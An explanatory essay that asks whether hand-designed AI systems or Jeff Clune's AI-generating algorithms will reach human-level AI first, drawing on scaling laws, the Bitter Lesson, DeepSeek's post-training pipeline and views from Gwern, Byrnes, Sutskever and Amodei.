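# Hand-designed or automatically generated: which route reaches human-level AI first?

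## What the two routes are

Human-level AI means an AI system roughly as smart as a person, or smarter, across the whole range of intellectual work. People who expect it to be built disagree about whether people or an algorithm will design it. In the manual route, people invent the system's parts, choose among them and fit them together, and the machine learns only the numbers inside. In the generative route, people write an algorithm that searches for the design, including the tasks on which the system trains. This use of "generative" is unrelated to "generative AI", which refers to programs that produce text or images.

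The contrast comes from the computer scientist Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) called the algorithm that would run the generative route an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. He thought either route could reach human-level AI first but leaned towards AI-GAs, mainly because learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones as computing power grew. The idea has since attracted investors. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* describes a company that plans to build self-improving AI through open-ended algorithms, and Pratty, in the news site Sifted, lists Clune as part of the startup's team.

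### Four things a system can learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas. The formula takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces numbers that stand for a label or the next word of a text.

The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The architecture is the formula's layout, which includes how many layers it has, what each layer computes and which layers feed into which. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights. It is usually some form of gradient descent, which measures the error on a batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. The optimiser is the rule that turns those measurements into changes to the weights. The training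 environment is whatever the network learns from, such as text, a set of tasks or a simulated world, together with whatever earns it a reward there.

People who call a system "learned" normally mean that it learned its weights and its makers chose everything else. But an algorithm can search for the other three as well. If *d* is any one of them, an inner loop trains a network under *d* until it has weights *w*(*d*). An outer loop measures how well the network performs with those weights, changes *d*, and runs the inner loop again, searching for the *d* with the best score. Researchers call this meta-learning. In ordinary machine learning, people act as the outer loop by trying a design, looking at its score and trying another.

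The usual method for designing the architecture automatically is to have a program generate many candidate layouts, train each one and keep the best. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) traces interest in this kind of search back to at least the 1980s.

Heaven compares learning the learning algorithm to the work of a school inspector who watches teachers with different techniques, checks whose pupils score best, and adjusts the teaching accordingly. Clune distinguishes two ways of doing it. In model-agnostic meta-learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues devised, the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop looks for starting weights from which a few steps of descent are enough to master a new task. The other way uses a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from each moment to the next. The outer loop sets the network's weights, which then stay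 fixed during a new task while the changing activity does the learning. The network itself has become a learning algorithm, which may differ from any that a person would have written.

A search can also generate the environment. Clune, Rui Wang and others at Uber built a program called POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), in which simulated two-legged robots cross obstacle courses. Once a robot can handle its course, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course, with a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps the new course only if at least one robot in the population can make progress on it and it isn't too easy for any of them. POET then copies the robot that does best on the new course and trains it further there. The search is still limited to the physics simulator and the kinds of obstacle that people chose in advance.

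### Clune's definitions

Clune divides the manual route into two phases. In Phase One, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention (which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others), better optimisers, normalisation schemes and forms of memory. He observes that most machine learning papers introduce or refine one block. He lists nearly sixty blocks and calls the list very partial. In Phase Two, some group works out how to combine the blocks into one thinking machine. Clune regards this as a separate and enormous job, since a block that works well with some blocks can fail with others. The most ambitious combinations he could cite in 2019 joined only about six to thirteen blocks.

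The phases describe the work better than its timing, because the laboratories that build large models now find building blocks and combine them at the same time, in each release of a product.

An AI-GA has three pillars, which match the three things a system can learn besides weights. They are learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments, including their rewards and the order in which the learner meets them. Clune thought the last pillar was the least studied and probably the hardest, and he described two approaches to it. The target-task approach generates the environments that best prepare a learner for a specified task. The open-ended approach has no final task and keeps producing new challenges and solutions to them, as evolution did, in the expectation that general intelligence will be among the solutions. Clune favoured the open-ended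 approach for an aim as distant as general AI.

An AI-GA starts with some hand-made parts, which might include neural networks of a certain kind, populations of learners, or a rule for moving learners between environments. Clune claims that it needs fewer such parts than the manual route, and different ones. Gradient descent can drive the outer loop as well as mutation and selection can, so an AI-GA does not have to imitate the mechanics of evolution.

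Clune also names a "mimic path", in which neuroscientists copy the brain in as much detail as they can, but he doubts it will be the fastest and sets it aside.

### Who chooses what in a 2026 model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, its makers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a reward for good attempts changes its weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one such model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in detail. The table follows that paper, except that the model's grading of its own work comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on its predecessor. The newer model keeps its predecessor's post-training recipe.

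| Part | Who or what chooses it | What that looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learning algorithm | 552 billion in the main network, after training on 45 trillion tokens of text and images |
| Architecture | People | 40 layers; each holds 384 specialist sub-networks, of which 6 work on any one token |
| Optimiser | People | Muon for most weight matrices, AdamW for normalisation weights and other small parameters, and a third rule for the large tables that represent tokens |
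| Training data | People, with models as filters | Domain experts help set the quality criteria; a small model grades documents that mix images and text |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | AI agents, in a pipeline that people designed | Agents write coding tasks and their tests, attempt them, inspect them and repair them |
| Reward | People and models together | Tests that agents wrote, a length penalty that people wrote, and the model's own grades where no simple check exists |

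The architecture and the optimiser are clearly designed by hand, but the tasks are not designed by hand in the same way. To make a coding task, one agent takes a real software project, checks that it runs, picks a starting point in its history and decides what a solution must achieve. Another agent sets up the files and the tests, and several more attempt the task. An inspector reads their attempts and looks for errors in the task and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and adjusts requirements that proved too easy or too hard. DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness.

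This is recognisably the target-task version of Clune's environment pillar, including a POET-like filter on difficulty. The raw material is public code and the recorded work of DeepSeek's staff and partners, and the aim is a model that is good at that sort of work. Clune anticipated this use of existing material in 2019, when he suggested that an environment generator could build tasks from what it found on the internet.

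The reward shows how finely the two kinds of choice can mix. DeepSeek wanted users to be able to set how hard the model thinks, on a scale *b* from 1 to 100. So its researchers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the number of reasoning tokens, up to a cap, with the coefficient

*k*(*b*) = *k*₀ · exp(−(*b* − *b*_min)/*τ*)

Here *k*₀ sets the overall pressure towards short reasoning, and *b*_min is the lowest effort level used in training. The penalty for a long chain of reasoning is large at low effort and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time *b* rises by *τ*. People designed this formula by hand and gave an economic argument for its shape. But the same training run can add the penalty to a score from tests that an agent wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* also explains that, on tasks no simple rule can check, the model grades attempts against written criteria, and reinforcement learning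 improves both its grading and its answers with only a small amount of human labelling.

The automated part may matter more or less than its share of the table suggests. DeepSeek did not change its post-training algorithms for this release, and attributes essentially all the gains from that stage to larger, more varied and more checkable tasks and environments. Those tasks and environments were the part of the process that DeepSeek had automated most. This is the company's own account, and it covers only post-training. The release also had a new architecture and better pre-training data, both largely the work of people.

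A model can also help build itself without choosing anything in the table. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes as Kimi, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it presented a list of architectural parts and a variant of the Muon optimiser as its team's designs. But late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation, rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips to make those programs faster. That work makes a design cheaper to train and use without changing the design itself.

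### Naming the winner

Clune declined to define general AI beyond "as smart or smarter than humans", and for the open-ended approach he relied on people knowing it when they see it. This vagueness matters because projects mix the two routes, the mix changes from year to year, and machines match people at different tasks at different times. A system will pass a lenient test of human level before any system passes a strict one. If agents keep taking over more of the work in the table, the first system to pass the strict test will therefore have been built with more automation.

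Clune expected projects to combine the two routes, and wrote that it would be "difficult in many cases to tell which path" a project belongs to. So even if everyone agreed on what counts as human-level AI, the question of which route arrives first would have no answer without a rule for deciding which route gets credit. At least three such rules are possible.

The first criterion is who designed the components. The manual route won if people chose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the environments of the first human-level system, and the generative route won if an algorithm found them. This criterion is the closest to Clune's definitions, and it is fairly easy to apply, since one can go through a system part by part, as in the table. Its weakness is that somebody must decide how much each part counts. Clune complicates this further by saying that the manual route would look more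 like an AI-GA if it turned out to need only a few basic principles from which the system learns everything else. That seems too generous to the generative route, because people who train a simple architecture on a great deal of data have still picked that architecture by hand.

One can instead classify a project by who directed the research, meaning who decided what to try next, read the results, and dropped the ideas that failed. By this standard, an architecture search that a researcher stops, rescores and restarts every week would be human-directed even if it produced every component automatically. A full AI-GA would run without such steering once its makers had started it.

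Under the third rule, the winner depends on where the decisive ideas came from. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits a design published in 2024 with inspiring the model's two-part layout, and attributes the Muon optimiser to other researchers' work from the same year. If an automated system won using those ideas, much of the credit would belong to the people who had them. Taken to its extreme, though, this rule makes a generative win impossible, because people write the first line of code in any AI-GA. The rule works only if the "decisive" ideas are those that separated the successful system from earlier near misses, and those may be clear only in hindsight.

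If a system built the way DeepSeek built this one had reached human level, the manual route would have won under all three rules. The rules give different results once AI systems do more of the designing. Suppose a hand-designed language model spends a year running experiments at a company and arrives at a new architecture, optimiser and set of training tasks, and the network it trains with them is the first to reach human level. The generative route wins under the components rule. The result under the direction rule depends on whether the staff were choosing the experiments or only paying for the computers. If the new architecture is mostly a rearrangement of attention layers, the win under the ideas rule could fairly go to the people who invented attention.

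## The case that scaling hand-designed systems is enough

Supporters of scaling think that a human-level system needs only a few general parts, that people already have most of them, and that bigger networks, more data and more computation will supply everything else. Clune doubts the manual route because he thinks it requires many building blocks, which people would have to finish finding and then fit together. If the supporters of scaling are right, people have nearly finished the design work, and an outer loop would have little left to find.

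### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern set out this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. The strong version holds that once people have an architecture that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, holds that people must rebuild something like a mammal's brain module by module, and that computation mostly helps them find the right algorithms. The weak version is close to the manual route as Clune describes it. The strong version is also manual, since people choose the architecture and the learning algorithm, but it leaves them far less to do.

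Gwern argues that a network trained to predict text must at some point learn to reason about whatever the text describes if its error keeps falling. The network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together, and each of these steps removes a lot of error. Later gains are much smaller. Gwern puts the difference between a network that picks "he" or "she" at random and one that always matches the pronoun to the name at less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the uncertainty in one coin toss). Yet the second network has learned something real about how people use names. The remaining errors are rarer still, and removing them takes more understanding, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt.

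Gwern admits he never found this argument convincing on its own, because many algorithms would be intelligent if given impossible amounts of computation, and text prediction could have been one of them. GPT-3 was better evidence. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. Its weights stay fixed while it does this, as they do in the recurrent networks that Clune hoped would learn their own learning algorithms. Clune had made that kind of meta-learning a separate research programme, but GPT-3 acquired a rough version of it as a by-product of its training.

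This is a problem for the long list. It also leaves unclear which route deserves credit, because no person wrote the procedure by which GPT-3 learns from its prompt; gradient descent found it. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that the ability would appear at that scale, or who could say what a still larger model would learn. So the scaling hypothesis gives grounds for expecting more ability from more scale, but not for predicting which abilities will come or when.

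Some people who have run research at the leading laboratories think the list of necessary ideas is already complete. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 interview, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, names three: language models built on the transformer (the attention-based architecture behind GPT-3 and most of its successors), scaled-up pre-training of those models, and reasoning. By reasoning he means that a model learns to work through a problem before it answers, much as a person needs scratch paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. People seldom write down their private thinking, so the model had to discover how to reason on its own.

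McGrew expects no further fundamental ideas in AI to emerge by 2035. He reasons that people at OpenAI could already see the plan in 2020, just after GPT-3: more pre-training, images as well as text, models that can use a computer, and more computation when answering. That plan was largely carried out over the next five years. However, this is a participant's recollection, and a plan that lasted five years may not last fifteen.

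Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a longer list of more mundane things. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, from February 2026, he repeated a view he had held since 2017, that clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot. Four are the amount of computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that a system can keep improving at, such as predicting text or earning a reward. The last two, which are the only ones that look much like the blocks on Clune's list, concern numerical stability, which means keeping the values inside a huge network from getting out of control.

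Amodei also reports that reinforcement learning now scales as pre-training did, with scores on many kinds of task rising steadily each time the amount of training is multiplied. He expects broader training to help reinforcement learning as it helped pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did badly on other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and began to do things like sensibly continue a list of house sizes and prices. In his account, reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. Here the case for scaling relies on automatic generation, because breadth in reinforcement learning takes an enormous number of tasks. DeepSeek already has agents write many of its coding tasks, which is the job Clune gave to his third pillar.

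### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights (not counting those that represent tokens and their positions) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each network's error, or "loss", which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The error fell smoothly as the networks and their training data grew. Doubling the number of weights reduced it by about 5%, provided the network had enough data and training.

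The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. For the scaling camp this finding is nearly as important as the curves, because a search over such choices can't gain much if the choices barely affect the result. But Kaplan and colleagues mostly varied a single human-designed architecture, so their finding doesn't show what a search might find outside it.

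Kaplan's team also misjudged how to divide extra computation between network size and training text. They calculated that someone with ten times the computation should make the network 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced part of the mistake to a training schedule that Kaplan's team had kept the same for long and short runs. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it across a large range of tests. This large gain without extra computation counts against the view that only computation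 matters, though the correction changed only the ratio of data to network size.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the error at the end of training, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

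The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, which gives an error of about 1.94. With ten times the weights and ten times the tokens, the terms fall to about 0.04 and 0.09, and the error to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), so this increase requires a hundred times the computation. An error of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing the next token from about seven equally likely options, and an error of 1.81 from about six. The reducible part of the error, which is the sum of the second and third terms, falls by about half.

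These constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was that *b* had been rounded from about 0.285. The other, which members of the original team confirmed, was a fault that had stopped the fitting procedure too early. The table compares the predictions from the two sets of constants.

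| | Published constants | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error no model can remove (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Extra error from limited size, Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Extra error from limited training, Chinchilla | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total with ten times the weights and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the newer constants, Chinchilla was already closer to the floor, and the hundredfold increase produces a smaller drop. The value of the floor, *E*, is still unsettled. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits part of the same data and gets about 1.9. The constants also depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, and they describe networks that use every weight for every token, unlike DeepSeek's.

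The more serious limitation is that the formula predicts error, and nobody has a comparable formula for turning error into ability. Gwern's pronoun example suggests that a drop of 0.1 could reflect a great deal of new understanding, but it could also reflect a great many memorised facts. McGrew, who believes in scaling, grants that returns diminish, because each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying computation again, which may mean waiting years for a new data centre. In 2025 he thought further pre-training work was mainly useful for trying out better architectures, so people with a nearly complete list of ideas were evidently still redesigning the first one.

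### "The Bitter Lesson" and its two readings

Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the same as that of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), though Clune cites the same short essay in support of AI-GAs. The essay reviews 70 years of AI research and finds that general methods overtook systems built on human knowledge in several fields. Chess researchers tried to program in a human understanding of the game, but a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go two decades later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features.

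Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Building in human knowledge helps at first, and researchers enjoy doing it, but the gains level off. Search and learning can keep using more computation as it gets cheaper, so they eventually outperform methods that rely on built-in knowledge.

People in the scaling camp take this as advice to stop adding clever parts. A transformer that learns from a vast amount of text is a general method that can use a great deal of computation, so they give it more. Clune takes the advice further. People designed the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training tasks too, and he expects search and learning to replace those designs just as they replaced the edge detectors.

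Both sides can cite Sutton. He wants people to build in "only the meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity of the world. Supporters of scaling can argue that gradient descent is a meta-method, so people may write it. Clune's side can point to Sutton's remark that the search "should be by our methods, not by us". In context, though, Sutton is discussing the search for good approximations to the world, such as ideas of space and objects, rather than who should write the learning algorithm, so the scaling camp's reading is more literal.

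This reading also fits Sutton's history better. In each field he describes, people stopped building in knowledge about chess, phonemes or edges, but they still wrote the search and learning algorithms themselves. Even the vision networks he praises keep convolution and a few invariances that people built in. His history has no example of a machine designing the learner, so Clune had to supply his own, mostly from architecture search. Still, Sutton's reason for the pattern isn't specific to those fields, and it also applies to the design of learners if computation becomes cheap enough for an outer loop to test designs freely.

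Sutton does not think scaling is enough. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), he argues that large language models are a dead end. As the host, Dwarkesh Patel, reconstructs the argument, the models cannot learn on the job, so we will need a new architecture however much we scale them.

### Byrnes on who writes the learning algorithm

One can agree with Sutton about that and still expect hand design to reach human-level AI first. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, defends such a view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He thinks people will write the inner learning algorithm and understand its principles. He rejects the idea that an automated search will produce general AI the way evolution produced the brain, with programmers who don't understand how the result works. People may still wrap an outer loop around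 the learning algorithm to tune settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and he counts architecture search as tuning of this kind.

He prefers a different comparison with biology, in which the program's source code corresponds to the genome, training to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the trained system to an adult. On this view, engineers do the work that evolution did.

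Byrnes argues partly from past inventions. People who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding aircraft over many generations in a simulator, and people directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. He explains this record by arguing that automated design works best for programs that take little compute to run, so that a search can try them millions of times, and that are too complicated for anyone to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture the shape and colouring of every sort of truck.

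A learning algorithm meets neither condition. Running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and it rests on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again, or that things are often made of other things. Byrnes adds that a learning algorithm discovered by blind search would run many orders of magnitude more slowly than a hand-written one, because its workings would be too opaque for programmers or their software tools to speed it up.

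Scaling laws weaken the point about expense, because they let researchers try a design on small networks and extrapolate. The point about simplicity is hard to reconcile with the mixture of optimisers, sub-networks and reward penalties in a model like DeepSeek's, although Byrnes could reasonably call much of that tuning. GPT-3 is an exception to the track record he cites, and he added it to the essay himself. It does a sort of learning as it reads, and an automated process produced that ability.

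Byrnes does not count this exception because he doubts that learning within the prompt is enough for general intelligence. A person working on a hard problem keeps revising what they know and builds on the revisions, while GPT-3's weights do not change after training. If learning within the prompt is enough, gradient descent will have found the learning algorithm that mattered, and Byrnes will have been wrong that humans would write it.

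Byrnes's position differs from McGrew's. Byrnes took GPT-3 as strong evidence that learning algorithms people can understand are good enough to reach human-level AI, but he also expected people to invent better ones than the transformer. The hand-designed route could therefore get there first even if its current components aren't sufficient.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

The best-known challenge to scaling came from Ilya Sutskever, an early believer in it who was OpenAI's chief scientist and later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Scaling had suited companies because adding data and computation was a low-risk way to get a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever did not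 believe that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do.

Sutskever's deeper complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. It is a much weaker explanation for mathematics and programming, which are recent inventions that people still learn reliably from a tiny fraction of the examples a model needs. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, and that machine learning is missing some principle. He has ideas about what it is but would not discuss them in public.

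Amodei concedes that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words when people learn from far fewer. He suggests that training does some of the work that evolution did for us, because a network starts from random weights and a newborn's brain doesn't. This seems weaker than Sutskever's account of how people learn algebra, since evolution didn't prepare anybody for algebra in particular. But the case for scaling doesn't depend on Amodei's explanation, because an inefficient learner can still reach human level if its makers can afford the data and computation.

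Sutskever later clarified that he expects scaling to keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This narrows the disagreement between the two sides and makes it harder to test.

Sutskever's objection gives little support to the generative route either. He expects researchers to find the missing principle and thinks they can do so without the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. If he is right, researchers still have at least one important block to find in Clune's Phase One. That would strengthen the case for AI-GAs only if the block proved too hard for people to find.

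### The mathematics of 2026

Within about a year of that interview, language models had produced two results that few people would have expected from a learner with a fundamental defect. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found (*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, The New York Times, 2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short logical conditions. The number of steps needed to try every choice doubles with each added variable. The hypothesis held that no algorithm could avoid exponential growth of this kind, and many other results in computer science relied on the hypothesis.

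The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of the company's internal Claude models had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

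On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts (Understanding AI newsletter, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Because a person had a larger part in this proof, the 3-SAT algorithm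 is cleaner evidence of what a model can do alone.

Even if the models lack some principle, they have done original work at the highest level of mathematics without it. This counts strongly against the idea that the existing approach would soon stop producing surprising results, if that is what Sutskever meant, but less against what he actually said. He expected further gains, and a model trained on trillions of words before proving a theorem still learns far less efficiently than a mathematician.

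It is also hard to tell how much scale contributed to the results of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI keep most of their training recipes private, and AI systems now help make new models. DeepSeek's account of its post-training suggests that a lab can make a lot of progress with better tasks and no new algorithms. The results are a success for scaling if the private recipes resemble DeepSeek's. If the recipes contain some new principle, Sutskever was right that the field needed research, and that research took less than a year. The manual route has advanced in either case.

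Mathematics favours these systems because a proof checker supplies a clear reward. Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says models already transfer a good deal of what they learn on checkable tasks to such work, but two proofs in Lean can't show how far that transfer extends.

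They also don't count for much against Clune's view, because he expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term, as hand-made features did in computer vision until about 2012, and to lose their lead later. The manual route wins only if that lead lasts until AI reaches human level.

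## The case that AI-generating algorithms will get there first

Clune gives five reasons for expecting hand-designed systems to lose that lead. Learned parts have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones, and evolution shows that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence. He also thinks an AI-generating algorithm needs fewer invented parts than the manual route, can use growing computation, and won't require anyone to assemble its parts into one machine afterwards.

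### From hand-made features to learned ones

Clune's clearest example of learned parts replacing hand-made ones is computer vision. In the early decades of AI, people tried to program the whole job of seeing, with poor results. They then wrote only the feature detectors by hand and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Two famous sets of features were HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) and SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). HOG divides a picture into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. In pedestrian detection, a simple learned rule used these records to decide whether each window of the picture contained a person. SIFT finds distinctive points and describes the patch around each one in a way that barely changes when the object is larger or rotated.

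Around 2012, researchers had enough pictures and computation to do without hand-designed feature detectors. They gave a neural network the raw pixels, and gradient descent set the weights in every layer, including early layers that learned to detect edges. The new systems were more accurate and easier to apply to new problems, because the same kind of network could learn different features for each one. Clune sees the same shift in speech recognition, touch and translation.

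But the networks of 2012 learned only their weights. The makers of AlexNet chose its layers, its learning algorithm and its use of convolution, an operation that detects the same small pattern anywhere in a picture. As vision systems began to learn features that researchers had once designed, researchers put more work into the architecture instead. Clune himself notes that they have designed architectures by hand for decades, "with especially intense effort since 2012".

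Clune's prediction requires the replacement to happen again at that level, where it is harder. Gradient descent can't directly determine whether adding a layer would help, and judging such a choice usually means training a network, so each trial takes a lot of computation. Clune answers that training deep networks also took a lot of computation in 2010. He also cites automated searches that had found the best-performing architectures on two heavily studied image benchmarks. Those searches are better evidence for his claim than the story of HOG and SIFT, because a machine chose part of the design. The HOG and SIFT story shows that researchers can be wrong about which parts they will always have to write themselves, but it doesn't help predict which part will be replaced next, or when.

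### Evolution as a working example

Clune says that learning as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it has worked once. Darwinian evolution, in which organisms reproduce with small changes and the survivors reproduce again, led from the simplest replicators to the human mind.

We know only that evolution itself produced human intelligence, and it had a whole planet and used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation". An AI-GA would have to be an abstraction of evolution that needs far less computation, and nobody knows which features it could leave out. One success also doesn't show how often evolution would produce intelligence if it started again. Clune more or less grants this when he lists, as a scientific benefit of AI-GAs, that we could use them to learn how likely intelligence is to emerge under the right conditions.

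The example of evolution also supports the manual route, because the human brain proves that a learner with a particular design can reach human level. But evolution shows that such a design can be produced without any understanding on the designer's part. A search could therefore find a system that uses the principles of intelligence even if people never work them out.

### Parts, computation and assembly

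Clune first describes an algorithm that bootstraps itself "up from scratch", but later explains that it would not begin with "a soup of atoms". His claim that people would have to supply fewer parts is a hypothesis, and his own sketch of the environment pillar casts doubt on it. An open-ended search needs a way of describing environments that is rich enough to go beyond obstacle courses, a definition of which differences in behaviour are interesting, and a reward for the program that generates the environments. Clune says he doesn't know what that reward should be.

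Clune's most promising idea sets two conditions for rewarding a new environment. Learners from earlier environments must do well in it sooner than beginners would, which rules out arbitrary puzzles unrelated to anything else. They must also make progress in it, which rules out environments that are trivial or hopeless. Even if this works, the generator might produce endless worlds that have nothing to do with ours, and Clune doesn't settle how to prevent that. Researchers on this route could skip inventing most of the building blocks of a thinking machine, but they would still have to invent several for a world that can produce one.

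The argument from computation has held up less well. An AI-GA can use more computation as soon as it becomes available, by running more learners in more environments. Clune wrote that if vastly more computation appeared overnight, he would become much more confident that AI-GAs would reach human-level AI first. He conceded that the manual route makes better use of limited computation. In 2019 it was reasonable to see this as a choice between an efficient method and one that would keep improving with more computation. A year later, Kaplan's team published scaling laws showing that hand-designed transformers also improve with more computation. The ability to use more computation now favours AI-GAs only if enlarging hand-designed models stops improving them well before human level.

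Part of Clune's worry about assembly was how scientists work. He thought combining dozens or hundreds of blocks might take a very large team years of effort, as the Apollo programme did, while science rewarded small teams for publishing a few papers a year. A small group could start on an AI-GA at once. Companies that combine blocks in every release have since mostly removed this organisational obstacle to assembly. AI-GAs also have an assembly problem, because their three pillars have to work together, and in 2019 Clune knew of no attempt to combine them.

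### If a few blocks are enough

Clune also concedes that the manual route might need only a few blocks instead of hundreds. Physicists have several times replaced a lot of complicated theory with one simpler framework, and the same could happen in AI. He replies that AI-GA research is itself a search for a small set of simple blocks, "so true unification would validate it".

This makes his claim hard to refute. He is right if a search finds the design of the first human-level system, and also if people find a short list of blocks and the system learns the rest. McGrew's three ideas and Amodei's seven ingredients would both count in his favour. Only a hand-built machine with a long list of parts would prove him wrong, and he has already argued that such a machine is extraordinarily difficult to build.

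The reply also undermines Clune's advice that the field move researchers and money from the manual route to AI-GAs. If a transformer trained on the web is a kind of AI-GA, people on the manual route were already doing AI-GA research and had no reason to move. Dropping the reply and asking only who or what chose the components would make his claim testable again, and would not affect the rest of his argument.

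Clune put no number on his preference for AI-GAs. He had "high uncertainty" about it, and elsewhere in the essay he calls the two routes roughly equally promising. He argues that even people who give AI-GAs only a 1% to 5% chance of getting there first should put a corresponding share of resources into them, and he thought the field was spending too little.

Funding each route in proportion to its chance of success is a crude rule, because funding should depend on how much the next researcher would achieve. But correcting for this strengthens Clune's case, since one more researcher usually makes more difference in a neglected field than in a crowded one. The argument is not evidence about which route will win, and someone who gives AI-GAs only a 5% chance could still accept it.

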